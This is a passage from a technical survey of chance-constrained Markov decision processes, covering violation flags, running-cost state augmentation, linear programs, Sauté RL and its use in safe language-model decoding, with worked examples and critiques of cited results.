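A forbidden state can only occur with a flag of 0, so there are $2S-|F|$ augmented states and the linear program has $HA(2S-|F|)$ variables. With $S=10$ states, $A=4$ actions, $H=20$ steps and $|F|=2$ forbidden states, it has 1,440 variables, compared with 800 without a chance constraint.

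It is possible to do better. Once the flag has dropped, nothing the decision-maker does can change the violation probability, so the best continuation maximises reward and ignores $F$. Backward induction on the original states gives the value $W_h(s)$ of that continuation, with $W_{H+1}=0$. Only the variables with a flag of 1 remain. Writing them as $y_h(s,a)$, and assuming that the process starts outside $F$, the objective and the chance constraint become

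$$\max_y \sum_{h}\sum_{s\notin F,\,a} y_h(s,a)\Big[r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'\in F}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,W_{h+1}(s')\Big],$$

$$\sum_{h<H}\ \sum_{s\notin F,\,a} y_h(s,a)\sum_{s'\in F}P_h(s'\mid s,a) \le \delta,$$

with flow equations for the safe states alone. The constraint adds up the probabilities that the first violation happens at step 2, at step 3 and so on. A run has only one first violation, so the sum is exact. This program has $HA(S-|F|)$ variables, or 640 in the example, which is fewer than the problem has with no chance constraint at all. Schmid and colleagues exploit the same fact in their bisection over multipliers. They compute the cheapest policy once and then repeat the backward induction only for safe states with a flag of 1.

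In the two-step example with a budget of 0, the best Markov policy earns 0.103 without the remembered bit and 0.2 with it, which is as much as a mixed policy can earn. Starting to take risky actions at the first step is worth 2, because the second risky action adds nothing to the probability of exceeding the budget. Starting at the second step is worth only 1 and uses just as much of the allowed probability, so the linear program allocates all of it to the first step. The resulting policy takes the risky action with probability 0.1 at the first step and repeats its choice at the second.

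### Reaching a target

Many tasks also require the process to get somewhere. In a reach-avoid task, a run succeeds if it reaches a target set $T$ before it enters any unsafe state. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* handles this with a flag that has three values:

| Flag | Meaning | Next value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no target state and no unsafe state so far | 2 if the next state is in $T$, 0 if it is unsafe, otherwise 1 |
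| 2 | the run reached the target in time | 2 |
| 0 | the run entered an unsafe state first | 0 |

The chance constraint is $\sum_{s,a}x_H(s,2,a)\ge 1-\delta$. A run that ends with a flag of 1 avoided every unsafe state but still counts as a failure because it did not reach the target. A run with a flag of 2 may later enter an unsafe state and still count as a success. If this is unacceptable, the flag also needs a transition from 2 to 0. When there are no unsafe states and the task is only to reach the target, the flag is never 0, so two copies of the state space suffice.

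The same technique works for any requirement that a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states, can check as the process runs. The augmented process then has one copy of the original states for each automaton state. Schmid and colleagues point out that researchers in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time, have long used this construction.

### Two deterministic policies and one coin

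An optimal policy needs to mix at most two deterministic policies, and Schmid and colleagues show that both can depend only on the state, the flag and the time step. Replacing the constraint with a multiplier $\lambda$ turns the problem on the augmented states into an ordinary MDP with a bonus of $\lambda$ for finishing with a flag of 1, and some deterministic policy of this form solves it.

Counting variables in the linear program leads to the same conclusion. At a corner solution, the number of positive variables is at most the number of flow equations for augmented states that the process reaches, plus one for the chance constraint. Each of these states needs at least one positive variable, for the action taken there, so at most one state can have two. The policy therefore randomises in at most one augmented state, at one step. Since a run passes through that point at most once, the decision-maker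 could instead randomise before the start, choosing between two deterministic policies that differ only there. The simplex method returns a corner solution, but an interior-point solver may return an equally good policy that randomises in more places and is harder to carry out.

Let $v_{\text{s}}$ and $v_{\text{c}}$ be the success probabilities of the safer and the cheaper policy, and let $\alpha = 1-\delta$ be the required probability. In these terms, the mixing formula from the bisection method gives the safer policy a weight of

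$$p = \frac{\alpha - v_{\text{c}}}{v_{\text{s}}-v_{\text{c}}}.$$

In one test problem from *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, a vehicle must reach a target with probability 60% at the lowest cost. The lower-cost policy succeeds in 51.72% of runs at a cost of 10.45, and the safer one in 64.04% at a cost of 13.57. Mixing them to reach 60% puts a weight of $8.28/12.32 \approx 0.672$ on the safer policy, and the average cost is $0.672\cdot 13.57 + 0.328\cdot 10.45 \approx 12.55$, as the paper reports. On this edge of the hull, each additional percentage point of success adds about 0.25 to the cost.

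The paper finds the two policies with linear programs whose variables are state values instead of probabilities. Its main program is the dual of the occupancy-measure program and yields the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$. It maximises only the value of the initial state, so it may leave the values of other states too low, and a policy based on them could choose wrong actions. Another linear program, with $\lambda$ fixed at $\lambda^*$, corrects these values. For a finite MDP, backward induction at $\lambda^*$ would also give the correct values. Two more rounds of backward induction, restricted to actions that are optimal at $\lambda^*$, then find the lowest-cost and the safest of the optimal policies.

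### Exact on the grid, approximate off it

The vehicle in these tests is a unicycle, a point that moves at a chosen speed and heading in a 10 × 10 square for 15 steps. Random disturbances affect both its position and heading, and its cost is the sum of its speeds. Position and speed are continuous, so *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* replaces the square with a grid of 11 × 11 states and allows 12 combinations of speed and heading. It estimates the transition probabilities from 400 simulated samples for each state and action. The table gives the average cost and success rate of each policy. The last column comes from 10,000 simulated runs of the optimal policy on the continuous dynamics.

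| Task | Required | Safest policy, grid | Optimal policy, grid | Optimal policy, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the safe set | 90% | 11.87 at 94.70% | 3.63 at 90.00% | 3.95 at 86.35% |
| Reach a target | 60% | 24.87 at 88.24% | 12.55 at 60.00% | 12.11 at 55.81% |
| Reach a target and avoid unsafe states | 25% | 12.20 at 26.82% | 9.51 at 25.00% | 9.39 at 23.40% |

In the safe-set task (the paper calls it invariance), giving up 4.7 percentage points of safety reduces the cost by 69%. A designer who asks only for the safest policy may therefore accept a much higher cost for slightly more safety. The computation took 391 seconds for the tasks with a two-valued flag and 579 seconds for the one with a three-valued flag, roughly in proportion to the number of copies of the state space.

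The optimal policy meets all three requirements to two decimals on the grid but misses all of them on the continuous dynamics. In the safe-set task, 13.65% of runs are unsafe, where 10% are allowed. With 10,000 runs the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference. The linear program is exact only for the grid model, which is a coarse approximation of the continuous dynamics.

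Schmid and colleagues (2026) show that using a regular grid lowers the probability of staying safe by at most about $N L V \Delta$, where $N$ is the number of steps, $L$ limits how fast the transition density changes with the current state, $V$ is the area of the safe set and $\Delta$ is the diameter of a cell. This bound shrinks in proportion to the cell diameter, but it can be far too large to be useful. For position noise of variance 1, as in the table, $L$ is about 0.097. If the safe set covers half the square, the bound for an 11 × 11 grid is more than 90, although a probability cannot fall by more than 1. A bound of 0.05 would require about 20,000 cells along each side.

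A remedy that takes less computation is to require a higher safety probability on the grid and simulate again. If the loss stayed at 3.65 points, a requirement of about 94% on the grid would give 90% on the continuous dynamics. This requirement is just feasible, since the safest policy achieves 94.70% on the grid and 92.72% on the continuous dynamics.

### Violating on purpose

The flag also shows an awkward property of the problem itself, which is that the policy has no reason to avoid unsafe states once a run has violated the constraint. In another unicycle test by Schmid and colleagues, the optimal policy keeps driving through the restricted area after entering it, because leaving would cost more and would not undo the violation. This behavior is the continuation $W$ from the smaller linear program, and it is optimal under the problem's objective.

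The policy may also break the constraint deliberately. Suppose that a run is still safe, that a careful continuation would cost $C$ and keep it safe with probability $q$, and that the cheapest continuation would cost $W$ and certainly violate. At the multiplier $\lambda$, being careful is worthwhile only if

$$C - W \le \lambda q.$$

The policy stops trying to stay safe when doing so would sacrifice too much reward. It also stops when safety has become unlikely, because stopping then lowers the probability of safety only slightly. A fishery model by Schmid and colleagues illustrates this second case, where $q$ is small. The aim is to catch as much as possible in 100 steps while keeping the stock at 13 units or more with a probability of at least 75%. Below that level the stock almost never recovers. When the stock is already at high risk, the optimal policy tries to catch whatever remains.

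A small example isolates the effect of a large $C-W$. An operator must keep a building cool for 10 days. Cooling costs 5 a day, and without it the building is too warm that day. The probability of one or more warm days may be at most 10%. The building has no randomness, so cooling every day would be safe and cost 50. The optimal policy instead cools every day in 90% of runs and deliberately leaves the building too warm for all 10 days in the other 10%, for an average cost of 45. No policy can do better, since a run without a warm day costs 50 and no run costs less than 0.

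The same happens in larger problems. In their 2026 paper, Schmid and colleagues simulate a unicycle in four obstacle courses where it must reach a target in 60% of runs. Under the optimal policy for the usual problem, the successful runs cost between 9.21 and 16.38 on average, depending on the course, and the failed runs cost less than 1. Most failed runs stay close to the start. Tolerating more failures makes more runs stay where they are, without lowering the cost of the successful ones.

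Schmid and colleagues (2023) conclude that the problem suits applications that return to the same initial state after every run, repeat very many times, and have a constraint that loses its meaning once it is broken. For other applications, the remedy is to change the problem, since a better algorithm would only find the unwanted policy faster.

### Repairs and their price

One option is to limit the number or duration of violations as well as their probability. In the building example, some such limits have the following effects:

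| Additional limit | What the policy must remember | Average cost | Warm days in a violating run |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | flag | 45 | 10 |
| 0.2 warm days per run on average | flag | 49 | up to 10 |
| 2 warm days in any run | number of warm days so far | 49 | 2 |
| 2 warm days in succession | flag and length of the current warm spell | 46.5 | 7 |

The limit on the average number of warm days is the easiest to add because it is one more linear inequality, $\sum_h\sum_{s\in F,a}x_h(s,0,a)\le 0.2$, and needs no further memory. But it still permits 10 warm days in 2% of runs. Capping the number in each run rules this out at the same cost, though it requires adding a count of warm days to the state, with the values 0, 1 and 2. If the process has random disturbances, there may be no policy that guarantees the cap. The designer can then limit the probability of exceeding it, which is also a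 linear constraint once the state includes the count.

Schmid and colleagues (2026) propose another objective, which ignores the cost of unsafe runs. Simply leaving those runs out would create a new perverse incentive, because the policy could improve its average cost by making a high-cost run unsafe. They therefore let the optimiser give each completed run a weight between 0 and 1. The weight multiplies both the run's cost and its contribution to the required safety, so the optimiser can drop a high-cost run from the objective without making it unsafe.

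In the four obstacle courses, this lowers the average cost of successful runs by 1% to 24%. The average cost over all runs rises by 1% to 27%, because failed runs are now genuine attempts to reach the target. The computation is much larger because the policy must depend on the cost so far. A 50 × 50 grid with 225 cost levels has 562,500 states, and each trial value of the multiplier takes 80 to 110 seconds.

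The new objective can leave ties. In the building example, it counts 90% of runs at a cost of 50 each and ignores the rest, so a policy that cools in every run ties with one that gives up in 10% of runs. Schmid and colleagues propose a further optimisation to pick the safest optimal policy, but the probability it maximises includes only the runs that count, and this is 0.9 for both policies. Maximising the probability of a safe run, whether or not the run counts, would select the policy that always cools. Schmid and colleagues report no noticeable ties in their larger experiments.

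### Infinite horizons

With no last step, there is no final flag to read. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, solve this by adding a marker for the moment of the first violation. If $b_t$ is the violation flag at time $t$, the marker is

$$\psi_t = b_{t-1} - b_t,$$

which is 1 at the first violation and 0 at all other times. Its sum over all times is 1 if the run ever violates and 0 if it never does. The chance constraint is therefore $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \psi_t\big]\le\delta$, an expected-cost constraint once more.

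They also add the current discount factor $\phi_t=\gamma^t$ to the state. The objective discounts future costs, but a violation counts in full whenever it happens. With $\gamma = 0.95$, costs after 50 steps have 7.7% of their original weight, so the penalty for a violation is 13 times as large relative to those costs as it was at the start. The optimal policy therefore depends on $\phi_t$ and becomes more cautious as time passes. Unlike in the finite-horizon problem, the exact linear program is then infinite even if the original MDP is finite, because $\phi_t$ takes infinitely many values. Cordiano and colleagues approximate the value function with neural networks instead.

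Feasibility is much harder to achieve over an infinite horizon. If every action carries a risk of at least 0.1% at each step, the probability of a violation is at least 63% after 1,000 steps and tends to 1. In a finite MDP, the process must be able to reach a set of safe states where some policy can keep it forever with no risk. With continuous states, the probability that the first violation happens at a given step must fall fast enough for the sum over all steps to stay below $\delta$. Cordiano and colleagues show that this is possible even with unbounded disturbances if a policy drives the mean squared distance from the origin to zero at a geometric rate and the run starts close enough to it.

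These results also require the dynamics and the cost per step to be continuous, the cost to be bounded, and the safe set and action set to be compact (closed and bounded). The process must have zero probability of landing exactly on the boundary of the safe set. The duality proof also needs Slater's condition, but the paper's formal statement of it has the sign reversed, so it requires only a policy that meets a looser limit.

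Their algorithm raises the multiplier when violations are too frequent and lowers it when they are rare. The claim that it converges to a feasible and optimal deterministic policy is more doubtful. The proof assumes that the violation probabilities of successive policies converge, but they may not, because the best policy can jump between always and never violating at the optimal multiplier, as in the two-step example. In a one-day version of the building example, the multiplier settles at 5 while the violation probability keeps switching between 1 and 0. With a limit of 10%, the optimum costs 4.5 and requires randomising, whereas the only feasible deterministic policy costs 5. Continuous disturbances may remove this gap in practice, but the proof does not use them.

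Cordiano and colleagues test the method on a unicycle that may hit an obstacle in at most 10% of runs. It hits the obstacle in 4.5% of 200 simulated runs from one starting point. These runs last 30 steps, so they cannot confirm a guarantee for all time. The team then simulates 500 runs from each of 185 starting points. The violation rate is within the limit for 168 of them, between 10% and 20% for 11, and above 20% for 6, with a maximum of about 71%. The team attributes such deviations to errors in the learned value function or too little training data.

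The comparison method is model predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead and replans after every step. From the same starting point, its average cost is 672.0 and it hits the obstacle in 17% of runs, while the learned policy has an average cost of 528.3 and hits it in 4.5%. Cordiano and colleagues attribute the lower cost to the short cut that their policy takes after a collision, but this can explain only a small part of the difference. Even if the learned policy's runs with a collision had zero cost, its other runs would average 553. Model predictive control was also limited to 10 seconds per decision, a limit it often reached near the obstacle, and it used a hand-picked intermediate target.

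## Cost-budget constraints: carrying the running total in the state

A cost budget requires more memory than the single bit needed for a safe set, because the remaining budget depends on how much the run has cost so far. Xu and Mannor, in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (2011), show this in a three-state example where the aim is a total reward of at least 0. The starting state offers no choice and gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the next state the decision-maker can hold, which earns 0, or gamble, which earns +1 or −2 with equal probability. Either action ends the process.

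| First reward | Total after holding | Total after gambling |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 2 or −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 or −3 |

Always holding succeeds when the first reward is +1, which happens in half of all runs. Always gambling succeeds with totals of 2 and 0, which have probability 1/4 each, so it also succeeds half the time. Choosing between the two actions at random averages these probabilities, which again gives 1/2. A policy does better if it holds after +1, which secures a total of 1, and gambles after −1, which brings the total up to 0 half the time. Its success probability is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac34$. A Markov policy can't base its action on the first reward, because the process is in the same state after either reward.

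The target becomes a cost budget if each step has a cost of 1 minus its reward. The total cost is then 2 minus the total reward, so the run reaches its target exactly when the total cost is at most 2.

### Why the running total is enough

Let $C_h$ be the total cost before step $h$, so that

$$C_1 = 0, \qquad C_{h+1} = C_h + c_h(s_h,a_h).$$

The augmented state is the pair $(s_h, C_h)$. As with the violation flag, the augmented process is Markov, because the old total and the new cost determine the new total. If the cost is random, as in the example, the decision-maker must be able to observe it.

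The Derman–Strauch lemma, applied to the augmented MDP, implies that a policy needs only the step, the state and the running total. For any history-dependent policy, some policy that uses only these three has the same probability of each combination $(s,C,a)$ at each step. These probabilities determine the expected reward. They also determine the violation probability, because the last combination fixes the final total, or its distribution if costs are random.

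Xu and Mannor constrain the total reward, which is also the quantity they maximise. When reward and cost are different quantities, the state needs to include a running total only for the cost. The decision-maker can ignore the reward earned so far because it adds the same amount to every possible continuation.

### The probability of staying within budget

Let $U_h(s,C)$ be the highest probability of finishing within the budget $B$, starting from state $s$ at step $h$ with a running total of $C$. At the end, $U_{H+1}(s,C)$ is 1 if $C \le B$ and 0 otherwise. Backward induction gives the earlier values:

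$$U_h(s,C) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P_h(s'\mid s,a)\; U_{h+1}\big(s',\,C + c_h(s,a)\big).$$

With random costs, the right-hand side also averages over the cost. In the example, the budget is 2, and the running total after the first step is 0 or 2. From 0, holding brings the total to 1 and always succeeds, while gambling brings it to 0 or 3 and succeeds half the time. From 2, holding brings the total to 3 and always fails, while gambling brings it to 2 or 5 and succeeds half the time. The best success probabilities are therefore 1 from 0 and 1/2 from 2, and their average is 3/4.

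The recursion also determines whether a chance constraint is feasible. Some policy satisfies it if and only if $\sum_s \mu(s)\,U_1(s,0) \ge 1-\delta$. Replacing the maximum with an average weighted by a given policy's action probabilities gives that policy's exact probability of success. This makes it possible to check a claimed solution without simulation if the model is known and the table is small enough to fill in.

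### The linear program

To maximise reward under the constraint, let $x_h(s,C,a)$ be the probability of being in state $s$ with total $C$ at step $h$ and taking action $a$ there. The program is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_x\quad & \sum_{h,s,C,a} x_h(s,C,a)\, r_h(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a}\ \sum_{C\,:\,C + c_H(s,a) > B} x_H(s,C,a) \le \delta,\\
& \sum_a x_1(s,C,a) = \mu(s)\,\mathbf 1[C = 0],\\
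& \sum_a x_h(s,C,a) = \sum_{s',a'} P_{h-1}(s\mid s',a')\; x_{h-1}\big(s',\,C - c_{h-1}(s',a'),\,a'\big)\quad (h \ge 2),\\
& x \ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

In the flow equations, probability moves from each old total to the total that includes the latest cost. Variables for impossible totals, such as negative totals when all costs are non-negative, are set to zero. Xu and Mannor use the same construction to reduce the problem to an MDP with an expected-cost constraint, and conclude that an optimal policy needs only the step, the state, the running total and randomisation.

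The machine operator, who may let wear exceed 3 in at most 10% of runs, can now find the best policy. Wear exceeds 3 only when the machine runs fast in both shifts and is hot for the second. The best policy runs the machine fast in the first shift. In the second, it runs the machine fast if it is still cool, and with probability 0.2 if it is hot. This policy earns 13.6, compared with 13 for one that always runs a hot machine slow.

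### When randomising helps

Randomising never raises the highest attainable probability of success. A randomised policy is equivalent to a random choice among finitely many deterministic ones, so its success probability is a weighted average of theirs and cannot exceed the largest. Xu and Mannor prove this for history-dependent policies, for policies that use the running total and for Markov policies.

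The argument fails once the probability becomes a constraint and reward the objective. The example has four deterministic policies:

| After +1 | After −1 | Success probability | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| hold | hold | 50% | 0 |
| hold | gamble | 75% | −0.25 |
| gamble | gamble | 50% | −0.5 |
| gamble | hold | 25% | −0.25 |

Suppose the required probability is 60%. The only deterministic policy that meets it succeeds in 75% of runs and earns −0.25. The linear program instead finds a policy that holds after +1 and gambles with probability 0.4 after −1. This policy succeeds in exactly 60% of runs and earns −0.1.

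Randomising is again unnecessary if the budget must hold with probability one. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a constraint that keeps the running total within budget at every step. The result holds because if a random choice among deterministic policies never exceeds the budget, none of the policies it may choose ever exceeds it, and the best of them has at least the average expected reward.

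They also show that such a constraint can make it essential to track the running total. Even with one state, two actions and two steps, a policy that ignores past costs can be arbitrarily far from the optimum, because it must either be too conservative or risk exceeding the budget.

### Counting the states

This method enlarges the state space in proportion to the number of possible totals. Suppose costs are whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 and there are 50 steps. The total can be anything from 0 to 50,000, so each original state may need 50,001 copies. Xu and Mannor also allow negative amounts, which roughly doubles the count. With two budgets and nonnegative costs, each original state may need a copy for every pair of totals, which is $50{,}001^2$, or about 2.5 billion copies.

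Much of this table is unnecessary. If costs cannot be negative, a run that has exceeded the budget stays over it, and the size of the overrun no longer matters. A single entry, "over budget", can then replace all totals above $B$:

| Totals in the table | One budget of 5,000 | Two budgets of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| all from 0 to 50,000 | 50,001 | 2.5 billion |
| 0 to 5,000 and "over budget" | 5,002 | 25 million |

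With one budget, the linear program can leave out the variables for runs that have gone over budget, just as it can leave out those for runs that have left a safe set.

Merging also works for totals so low that the remaining steps cannot push them over the budget. Few runs exceed a budget of 45,000, so merging the high totals saves little. But a run with 10 steps left and a total of 35,000 or less is certain to stay within that budget, as is a run with a correspondingly lower total at an earlier step. Merging at both ends leaves at most 5,000 undecided totals at any step.

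Negative costs, which McMahan and Zhu use to model refuelling stations on a vehicle's route, limit these savings. If only the final total must be within budget, a run that goes over budget may still come back under it, so the table must keep the run's exact total as long as that is possible. If the total must stay within budget at every step, as in their problem, the first overrun is final and over-budget runs can still be merged.

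The table can also omit totals that never occur. If every cost is either 0 or 1,000, there are 51 possible totals after 50 steps, not 50,001. McMahan and Zhu therefore build their augmented states forwards from the start, adding only the combinations of state and total that some sequence of actions can reach. Because their budget must hold with probability one, they also drop any action that could exceed it immediately. Some of the remaining combinations may still leave only actions that risk an overrun later. A chance constraint with $\delta > 0$ lets a few runs exceed the budget, so a solver cannot drop actions on this basis, but it can still list only the totals that can occur.

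Even after merging, the program can be large. With 10 states, 4 actions, 50 steps and a budget of 5,000, it has about 10 million variables, compared with 2,000 for an expected-cost constraint. The alternative is again bisection over Lagrange multipliers. Each trial multiplier then requires a backward induction over about 2.5 million combinations of step, state and total.

### Why the method is pseudo-polynomial

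Xu and Mannor prove that, for whole-number rewards, the running time is polynomial in the number of steps, states and actions and in $K$, the largest absolute reward in a single step. The method is pseudo-polynomial because its running time depends on the value of $K$, not just on its number of digits. Recording the same costs to the cent instead of to the euro may make the table 100 times as long, although the decisions are no more complicated.

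McMahan and Zhu express the same dependence in terms of precision, the number of digits needed to write the costs. Their method takes polynomial time if the number of digits grows no faster than the logarithm of the size of the MDP. Costs with few digits, such as minutes, whole litres or counts of failures, therefore cause no difficulty. Prices with many digits are harder, and rounding them makes the table smaller but introduces error. Xu and Mannor also prove the problem NP-hard, so some such difficulty is unavoidable in the worst case.

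Additional budgets have a more severe effect. Three budgets of 5,000 would give 125 billion combinations for each original state.

### A machine-replacement experiment

Xu and Mannor test the recursion on a machine with four states of wear. In each of 20 steps, the operator can leave it alone, which costs nothing and adds one level of wear, or replace it, which makes it new. Replacement costs 1 at the first level of wear. At the second and third levels it costs 1 with probability 60%, and otherwise it costs 3 at the second level and 5 at the third. They compute one policy that minimises the average cost and five that maximise the probability of keeping the total cost to at most 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9. In 1,000 simulations of each policy, each of the five does best at its own target.

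For a problem this small, the recursion also gives exact values. The following figures are for a machine that starts new and that the operator must replace at the third level.

| Total cost at most | Policy with the lowest average cost | Policy for this target |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 13.0% |
| 6 | 0% | 21.6% |
| 7 | 0% | 44.6% |
| 8 | 60% | 74.4% |
| 9 | 60% | 100% |

The policy with the lowest average cost replaces the machine seven times at the first level and once at the second. It costs 8 or 10, with an average of 8.8. Replacing the machine nine times at the first level always costs 9. An operator with a budget of 9 can therefore eliminate a 40% risk of overspending by accepting an average cost 0.2 higher.

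The policy for a target of 8 depends on the running total. As in the three-state example, the operator takes larger risks after an expensive start. One optimal version first lets the machine reach the second level and then replaces it. If that replacement costs 1, seven replacements at the first level complete the 20 steps at a total of exactly 8. If it costs 3, the remaining budget of 5 is too small for seven more replacements. The operator then makes three replacements at the first level and two at the third, and meets the target only if both third-level replacements cost 1, which has probability 36%. The policy therefore succeeds with probability $0.6 + 0.4\cdot0.36 = 0.744$.

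Xu and Mannor report a relative error below 1% for their simulations, which is plausible for average costs but not for the success frequencies. With 1,000 runs and a true probability of 44.6%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, or 3.5% of the value. The experiment is also far too small to test how the method scales, since no run has a total cost above a few dozen.

### The remaining budget in reinforcement learning

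Reinforcement learning methods learn a policy from real or simulated runs, often with a neural network in place of a table. They can use the remaining budget, $B - C_h$, as an additional input. This carries the same information as the running total, but success means finishing with a remaining budget of at least 0 whatever the starting budget, so one table or network can serve many budgets.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, made this a general technique for constraints that must hold with probability one. They discount costs, and their version of the remaining budget, $z_t$, follows the rule

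$$z_0 = B, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by the discount factor $\gamma$ rescales the budget at each step so that the same rule applies at all times. The task cost is unchanged while $z_t$ is at least 0 and becomes infinite once $z_t$ is negative. This makes the constraint part of the objective, so one can apply any standard algorithm to the resulting problem. Sootla and colleagues implement the method as a wrapper around the simulated environment and apply it to five existing algorithms.

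They prove that if this problem has an optimal policy with a finite expected cost, the policy is also optimal for the original problem and stays within budget with probability one. But if every policy has some chance of exceeding the budget, however small, every policy has an infinite expected cost and the theorem does not apply. This could easily happen when costs have unbounded random noise.

In practice, Sootla and colleagues replace the infinite penalty with a large number $n$. They prove that the optimal values converge to those under the infinite penalty as $n$ grows. For any fixed $n$, a policy may accept a small risk of violation if avoiding it would worsen the objective enough, so this trade-off, rather than a $\delta$ chosen by the user, determines the violation probability. On a double pendulum, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but values of 10,000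 and more produced new ones, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems in training.

On a simpler pendulum task, none of the wrapped versions of three algorithms exceeded the budget in tests of 5 trained policies with 100 runs each. Sootla and colleagues describe these policies as safe with probability one, but at 95% confidence, 500 runs without a violation are also consistent with a violation probability of up to about 0.6%. On a harder navigation task, a few runs exceeded the budget.

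They also removed the remaining budget from the policy's input while keeping the penalty. On the double pendulum, the policy became overcautious, left part of the budget unused and performed much worse at the task. On the simpler pendulum, performance dropped only slightly, because all runs started from similar positions and the remaining budget at a given time was nearly the same in each.

Sootla and colleagues trained a policy for a budget of 60, and it also worked for budgets of 40 and 80, although some runs exceeded the budget. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 improved compliance. The method does not prevent violations during training, and they did not test it with several constraints.

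### Softer penalties and earlier pruning

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) changes how the method handles a violation. It argues that a flat penalty treats a tiny overrun like a huge one and so gives a learning algorithm little guidance on how to improve. It also cites a proof that dynamic programming cannot optimise all-or-nothing objectives of this kind in infinite-horizon discounted problems. The recursion for $U_h$ avoids this difficulty because it has a last step to start from.

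In 2024, Jiang, Mai and colleagues proposed an alternative in which the penalty is proportional to the total cost of a run that exceeds the budget. Larger overruns receive larger penalties, but the penalty still jumps at the boundary. With a budget of 25, a total of 25 has no penalty, while a total of 26 has a penalty for all 26 units.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires instead limit the expected excess over the budget, $\mathbb{E}\big[(\sum_h c_h - B)_+\big]$, where the subscript means negative values count as zero. Their algorithm takes the running total as an input and estimates the distribution of future cost, not only its average. They test it with a budget of 25 on a simulated car that drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. The table compares it with two variants, using 5,000 episodes for each.

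| Training | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| limit on average cost, many budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| limit on expected excess, many budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| limit on expected excess, only this budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

Limiting the expected excess instead of the average reduces the share of episodes over budget by almost three quarters and lowers the reward by only 2%. The expected excess falls from about 7.6 to 0.6. But a user who needs a violation probability of at most 5% cannot specify that limit directly, because the constraint contains no $\delta$. The user can either train for a single budget or give the policy a smaller budget than the true one, and then measure the resulting violation probability.

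A neural network also avoids the need for a table whose size multiplies with each added kind of cost. For a task with three kinds of cost, Moghimi and Ávila Pires add three numbers to the network's input. However, the policy is no longer guaranteed to be optimal, and they name the lack of theoretical analysis as a key limitation of their method.

*Beyond Hard Constraints*, a method for learning from recorded data, rules out dangerous actions before the policy chooses. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) first estimates, for each state and remaining budget, whether the run can still finish safely, and then removes the actions that would make this impossible. For a finite MDP with known probabilities and a budget that must hold in every run, the smallest sufficient budget $m_h(s)$ follows from

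$$m_h(s) = \min_a\Big[c_h(s,a) + \max_{s'\,:\,P_h(s'\mid s,a)>0} m_{h+1}(s')\Big], \qquad m_{H+1}(s) = 0.$$

This requires no table of totals, because it uses only the worst next state, regardless of its probability. For the same reason, it is too strict for a chance constraint with $\delta > 0$, which allows some runs to exceed the budget.

Adding a running total to the state creates more states but need not require more data. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, point out that when the cost function is known, so is the rule for updating the total. The learner therefore needs to estimate only the transitions of the original process and can pool observations from all totals. Their constraint limits a long-run average rather than a probability, so they replace the infinite penalty with one whose change per step is bounded. The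 computation still grows, because their grid of totals can have up to about $4T^{3/2}$ values for $T$ steps of learning, or about 23 million for the 32,000 steps in their experiment.

### Language-model decoding

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies Sauté RL to language model text generation. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and each action adds the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A separate model assigns a safety cost to partial responses. The remaining budget is updated as in Sauté RL, and the task cost becomes infinite once the budget is used up. The method, InferenceGuard, changes how the system selects text without changing the language model's weights.

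A small network, the critic, predicts whether a partial response will finish within budget. Carrying the running total in the state gives the critic the remaining budget directly, so the network doesn't have to infer that budget from the text. The total adds no information here, because the state already contains the entire text, which determines every past cost.

The theoretical guarantee is that an optimal policy stays within budget with probability one. It depends on several conditions:

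- Safety costs are never negative, so that later text cannot win back a budget that is already spent.
- The language model's internal representation, which the critic uses in place of the text, preserves the costs and transitions of the original process.
- An optimal policy with a finite expected cost exists, which requires that some way of responding always stays within budget.
- The system actually finds that optimal policy.

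InferenceGuard does not meet the last condition. It samples a limited number of continuations, keeps the most promising ones and repeats. While a response is unfinished, it accepts a continuation if the critic predicts a probability above 0.5 of finishing within budget. The critic learns from the unmodified language model's responses, so its predictions can also be wrong for the text that the search selects.

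With a budget of 10 and prompts from a publicly available safety dataset, Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, stayed within budget in 91.04% of its responses. Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, did so in 100%. About 9% of Alpaca's responses therefore exceeded a budget that, in theory, an optimal policy would never exceed. Ji and colleagues count a response as safe if its cost score stays within the budget, so harmful text that the cost model scores too low still counts as safe. They leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model produce harmful text, to future work.

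## Judging whether a case is hard: the complexity results

A table of running totals solves any cost-budget problem with whole-number costs exactly, but it may need an entry for every unit of the budget. Complexity results make it very unlikely that another exact method could avoid this in every case, because such a method would also quickly solve famous problems for which no fast algorithm has been found in decades. The results also help to judge a particular case, because they show how the difficulty depends on the form and number of the constraints, the size of the numbers and the policies allowed.

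### Knapsack as a chance-constrained MDP

In the knapsack problem there are $n$ items, each with a weight $w_i$ and a value $v_i$, and the aim is to choose the most valuable selection whose total weight is at most a capacity $B$. All these numbers are whole. The problem is NP-hard, and a chance-constrained MDP can represent it directly:

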